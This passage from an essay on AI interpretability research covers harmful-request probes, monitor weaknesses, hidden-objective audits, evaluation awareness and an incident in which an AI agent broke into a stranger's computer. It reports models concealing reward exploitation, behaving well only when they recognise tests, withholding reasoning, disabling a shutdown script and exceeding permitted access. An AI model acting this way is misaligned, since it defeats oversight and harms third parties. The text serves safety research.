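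One ordinary probe trained on long requests missed only 1.3% of long attacks. But training on long requests took 22 times the resources, so Kramár and colleagues looked for designs that could learn from short examples.

The paper describes its probes in places as better than language models, but its main results are less favourable. On an overall error score that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, the language model Flash scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. The uncertainties are wide, so it is fairer to say that the probe performs comparably with a tiny fraction of the computation. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, and all requests were short, the selected probe would still raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught, and Flash about 33.

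Combining the probe and the language model in a cascade worked better than either alone. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than Flash by itself, and some cascades did better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. But an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the language model. The plain probe, for example, could rate long attacks as safe as ordinary text.

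Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied only what users write, not the model's replies.

A company that updates its model has to recheck the probe's alarm threshold, which can stop working even if the probe still ranks requests correctly. Suppose scores for harmless requests are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 3.4%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary model updates shifted false-alarm rates while AUROC changed little. Resetting the threshold with stored or fresh harmless examples fixed the problem. Resetting it from live traffic was less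 safe, since the mix of requests changes and an attacker could manipulate it.

### Why rare cases are hard to keep

Hendrycks argued that short explanations leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule works. Probes and other summaries miss them too. Averaging over tokens hid a short attack in a long request, and a label based on English text failed in French. The autoencoder's reconstruction left out information, and this hurt performance about 27 times as much on unfamiliar data as on familiar data. In each case, people could have tested the summary on ordinary inputs and found almost nothing wrong.

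Rare cases carry much of the risk, partly because people find and fix common faults first and partly because attackers look for the rare ones. If one wording in 10,000 gets past an alarm, an ordinary user may never write it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The failure rate on ordinary traffic is then a very poor estimate of the danger.

The best reply to the edge-case argument is that a developer who catches a model misbehaving once or twice may be able to build a detector for that kind of misbehaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi (2026) trained probes with between one and ten positive examples. On average, adding many negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of each, and harmless examples are plentiful. Larger models needed fewer positive examples. The edge-case argument is strongest against claims that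 a model has no dangerous behaviour of any kind, including kinds nobody has seen.

### One layer among several

In a related argument from 2025, Neel Nanda said he expects neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI systems far more intelligent than people. He tentatively defines "highly reliable" as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once accepted a popular argument that people must look inside AI systems because a deceptive system could say whatever people want to hear, while faking its internal processing would be much harder. He now objects that this argument holds tests of behaviour to a strict standard without applying the same standard to interpretability.

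His reasons are mostly practical. Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no correct answer to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain many odd rules and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner structure. He guesses that deception would belong to the cleaner part but says he can't be sure. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers can't interpret it with their tools.

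He also thinks it would be extremely hard to prove a negative, such as that a model contains no circuits for deception. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceiving them, and a probe flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the probe doesn't flag this model, the chance of deception falls to about 1.2%. But if the probe flags this kind of deception no more often than it flags honest models, the chance stays at 10%. People who don't know which case they are in can't tell how much the lack of a flag should reassure them. A flag is more useful because it gives them something specific to investigate.

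Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. Probes that take little compute would run first and trigger slower checks, such as having a second model read the first one's written reasoning. Even a method that misses a lot is worth adding if it catches problems the others miss. Nanda is less pessimistic about the powerful systems that might come before superintelligence, and he admits that large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries he can't foresee.

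A second layer helps less the more its errors overlap with the first layer's. On attacks disguised as stories, the selected Gemini probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. If both checked every request and their errors were independent, about 8.8% of these attacks would get past both. If the probe also missed every attack that Flash missed, 20.7% would get through, the same as with Flash alone. Checking every request with both would also combine their false alarms and lose the probe's cost advantage.

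## Whether partial understanding is enough for practical safety work

Nanda's case for several imperfect defences leaves open how researchers should spend their time. They can keep trying to explain whole networks, hoping a full explanation will support stronger guarantees, or they can apply the understanding they already have to current models' safety problems. Within about a year, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both announced that they had moved towards the second approach.

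### The pragmatic position

Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, why their team at DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now picks problems that it thinks people must solve before AI systems match humans at most intellectual work.

They recommend starting from a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Nobody can study future models yet, so the researcher looks for a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model. A good proxy task is one whose solution would convince her that the long-term goal was closer. She first tries the methods that take the least effort, including rewording the prompt, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.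 She invents a new method only if these fail.

This advice comes partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. The researchers judged their autoencoders by reconstruction error. Better designs reduced it, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. They learned more from tasks where an autoencoder could clearly fail, such as detecting harmful requests, where ordinary probes did better. They still think autoencoders are good for finding things nobody thought to look for.

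They also doubt that complete reverse-engineering is close. Reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing, and when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, use other software and act over many turns, so there is far more computation to explain than in a single prediction.

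The researchers want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five years. Someone confident that it is decades away has less reason to hurry. The researchers would still recommend frequent tests, because they think quick feedback speeds up research on long-term problems too.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

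Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to break networks into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of his reasons is that the chain of thought is becoming a less complete record of a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

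A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch only the harmful plans that appear there. Suppose 90% of harmful plans appear in the reasoning and the monitor catches 95% of those. It then catches about 86% of all harmful plans. If only half of the plans appear, the same monitor catches about 48%, and even a perfect one would catch 50%. Lindsey therefore wants better tools that inspect activations directly.

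His other reasons are that developers increasingly have to explain real misbehaviour and predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic still does basic research, and Lindsey lists the science of model cognition and of generalization (how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations) alongside the applied work. The team is also still refining its tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the Jacobian lens that discards noisy positions in the text and more reliably reveals intermediate reasoning steps that the model does not write out.

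In its statement, DeepMind's team is less enthusiastic about basic science without clear milestones. It allows curiosity-driven work, but aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising and expects researchers to validate their findings on an objective task. The team describes complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and does not ask others to stop pursuing it.

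### The reply from the ambitious side

A tool that does well on a proxy task with current models may fail on future ones. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss a model that planned its deception without writing it down. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways in which doing well on a task no longer means progress toward its goal. That helps with differences people can imagine, but future models may differ in ways they can't.

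Defenders of ambitious work can also argue that researchers often learn useful things before anyone has a use for them. Researchers found directions for concepts in word vectors long before anyone needed to suppress a chat model's representation of being tested. The Assistant Axis is another example. According to the DeepMind statement, Lu's project began with the vague question of what "the Assistant" is, and the researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. The idea of using the axis to resist jailbreaks came later. Lindsey, who supervised the project, told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

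This is a strong argument for leaving room for exploration, though less so for trying to explain everything. The Assistant Axis came from a few months of curiosity about one question, and researchers could use it without knowing how the rest of the network worked. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's team can reasonably explore more freely than most because it is often among the first to examine a new model.

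Ambitious work can go out of date too. A complete set of neuron labels describes one network, so it helps with the next only if similar features and circuits recur there. If they do, and if Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, thorough study would take less work and its results would stay useful for longer. The pragmatic researchers could accept this without changing their method, since they say they will welcome any technique, however complex, that beats simpler ones on a task that matters.

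### An audit with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover a goal hidden in a language model. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its replies in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid revealing that it was doing so.

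The model also began to exploit flaws that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. If it had just learned a set of odd habits, it would have repeated only the ones it was trained on.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data, and prompts designed to expose the objective.

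The experiment is good evidence that people can find a planted objective with incomplete tools, but much weaker evidence about which kind of access they need. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed, it would be the team without access a quarter of the time. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much looking inside the network helped and how much reading the data did. Training documents about flawed reward models give an investigator a very large clue, and there might be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident.

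The pragmatic approach cannot avoid a trade-off between studying realistic models and being able to check the results. Researchers can mark an investigation right or wrong only if someone knows the answer, and people usually know the answer because they planted it. Nanda and colleagues recommend hidden-goal experiments as proxy tasks, but they also warn that deliberately constructed models may have quirks that real ones lack. Real models are a better place to look for real faults, but researchers have no known answers to check their findings against.

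Outside auditors are starting to get more of the access that the successful teams had. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training data and saved copies of models. Among other claims, it will assess whether OpenAI's monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards. thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

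### Tests that a model recognises

Claude Sonnet 4.5 presented a problem with no planted answer. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations and repeated the tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. This is the leading example of useful partial understanding in the DeepMind statement. The researchers knew very little about how Sonnet 4.5 worked as a whole, but they could show that a clean test result was misleading.

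It is less clear how far the 8% can be trusted. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate without that awareness may be higher. Steering also has side effects, and some of the bad behaviour could come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its suspicion. Lindsey's team found that several directions stopped the model from writing about being tested without making it misbehave, so the absence of such remarks is not enough to show that the steering worked. The team also could not simply pick the direction that produced the most misconduct, because it would then be creating the behaviour it was trying to measure. A useful control is to steer with random vectors of the same size and measure how much misconduct they cause.

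OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluation rewards, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A developer therefore cannot correct a score by assuming that test awareness always raises it. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its scores did not match the rates in real use.

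### Translating activations into sentences

A direction for evaluation awareness helps only someone who already suspects that the model has it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for examining activations without first choosing what to look for. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, producing ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to reduce the difference between h and ĥ.

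If the description of an activation leaves out something that shaped it, the second copy of the model will usually rebuild the activation badly from that description. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but people have to label its features, whereas this description is already in ordinary sentences.

However, the training does not require the sentences to be true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "a rainy afternoon" stands for a suspicion of being tested. The second copy could then rebuild the activation perfectly even though a person reading the description would learn nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models they measured. They also checked their main cases with independent methods, which is the right precaution for a technique with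 this weakness.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. No one could have found these cases by reading the transcripts alone.

The researchers also ran an automated version of the hidden-objective experiment, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Their success without that data partly addresses the doubt about the 2025 experiment, because they had no incriminating documents to find. But the misalignment was planted, so the result is weaker evidence about faults that arise on their own.

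### A break-in by Claude Opus 4.6

In January 2026 an early version of the same model broke into a real organisation's computer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines this and three other such incidents, all of which happened during security exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

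SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model was supposed to break into a practice machine but made the task impossible by accidentally giving that machine a duplicate network address. It tried to quit eight times, but the exercise had no working exit. It then looked for other ways to finish, came across the real computer, and used a password it found in a file to gain administrator access. It collected more passwords, changed settings and viewed one person's private information.

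Investigators wanted to know whether the model realised that it was attacking a stranger. The possibility came up in only 1% of the blocks of its written reasoning, and these clustered around one point in the run. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it described the computer as a purpose-built target in 79% of its answers. In the other 21%, it accepted that the machine was real but treated it as part of the exercise. It never said that the owner was probably an unrelated third party.

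The answers given afterwards are weaker evidence than the reasoning written during the break-in. A model that looks back at a transcript produces a new explanation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 showed that such explanations can be wrong. The written reasoning mentions the possibility of a real victim and later stops mentioning it, but doesn't show why.

There are at least two explanations. The model may have weighed the evidence and concluded that the machine was part of the exercise, or it may have reached that conclusion because it wanted to carry on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents the company had found by then partly to such motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company was less worried about the January case than about the other three because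 the model had tried several times to stop.

In such a case, activations can provide evidence that a transcript lacks. The figures above all come from the model's words, and the audit of Opus 4.6 had already shown that the model could hold a belief about its situation without writing it down. If a representation of a real victim stayed active after the model stopped mentioning the subject in its reasoning, that would be strong evidence against an honest mistake. If the representation faded at the same moment, an honest mistake would be more likely. Lindsey writes that investigations like this often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that his team has put substantial work into them.

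But even a perfect reading of the model's belief would not show why the model held it. A model may represent the stranger's computer as part of the exercise because it reasoned fairly or because that conclusion was convenient. Investigators could try to tell the two apart without access to activations by changing the incentive. They could recreate the moment of discovery in a sealed copy of the environment, once with the original task unfinished and once with it already solved. If the model recognised that the computer was a stranger's only when it had nothing to gain from the attack, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning.

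### What each method contributed

Plain reading of transcripts found all four break-ins but nearly missed one. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out the set containing the January case, which the company discovered only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, roughly 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude might still overlook the kinds of excuse that other Claude models make.

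Sometimes reading a model's chain of thought is enough to explain and correct its behavior. In an experiment described in the DeepMind statement, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown, which looks like a drive for self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Tracing the computation inside a model of that size would have taken far longer. However, this approach depends on the model writing down its confusion, which newer models seem to do less.

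Directions have been most useful when people knew what they wanted to change and had no other easy way to change it. It is hard to write a test so realistic that a capable model never suspects it, so subtracting a direction was a sensible choice for Sonnet 4.5. Casademunt and Juang, supervised by members of the DeepMind team, had training data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations while the model trained. This prevented problems such as emergent misalignment without changing the data.

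Aggregate measures contributed little to the audits, but one of them gave another DeepMind-supervised project its starting point. Venhoff and Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared the trained model with the original, token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a single number for how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ p log(p/q),

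where p is the probability that the trained model gives each possible next token and q is the probability from the original. If the trained model gives "Wait" a 50% chance and the original gives it 5%, D is about 0.83, treating all other tokens as one. If the figures are 90% and 88%, D is about 0.002.

The original and trained models showed almost no difference on most tokens. Large differences appeared at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. The researchers guessed that the original model already knew how to backtrack but not when. They let it write the text and used the trained model only to trigger backtracking, through a steering direction. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The divergence showed which tokens to examine, but the researchers had to read those tokens and intervene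 to find out what the difference meant.

Nobody had to trace a circuit to reach the main finding in any of these cases, partly because an attribution graph explains only a single prompt. The January break-in unfolded over a long series of commands and replies, so an investigator would first have to know which step to examine. Circuits might help most after other methods have narrowed the search. Reading showed where the possibility of a real victim appeared, and activations could show whether it persisted. Explaining how the model discarded that possibility would require tracing the computation from that point.
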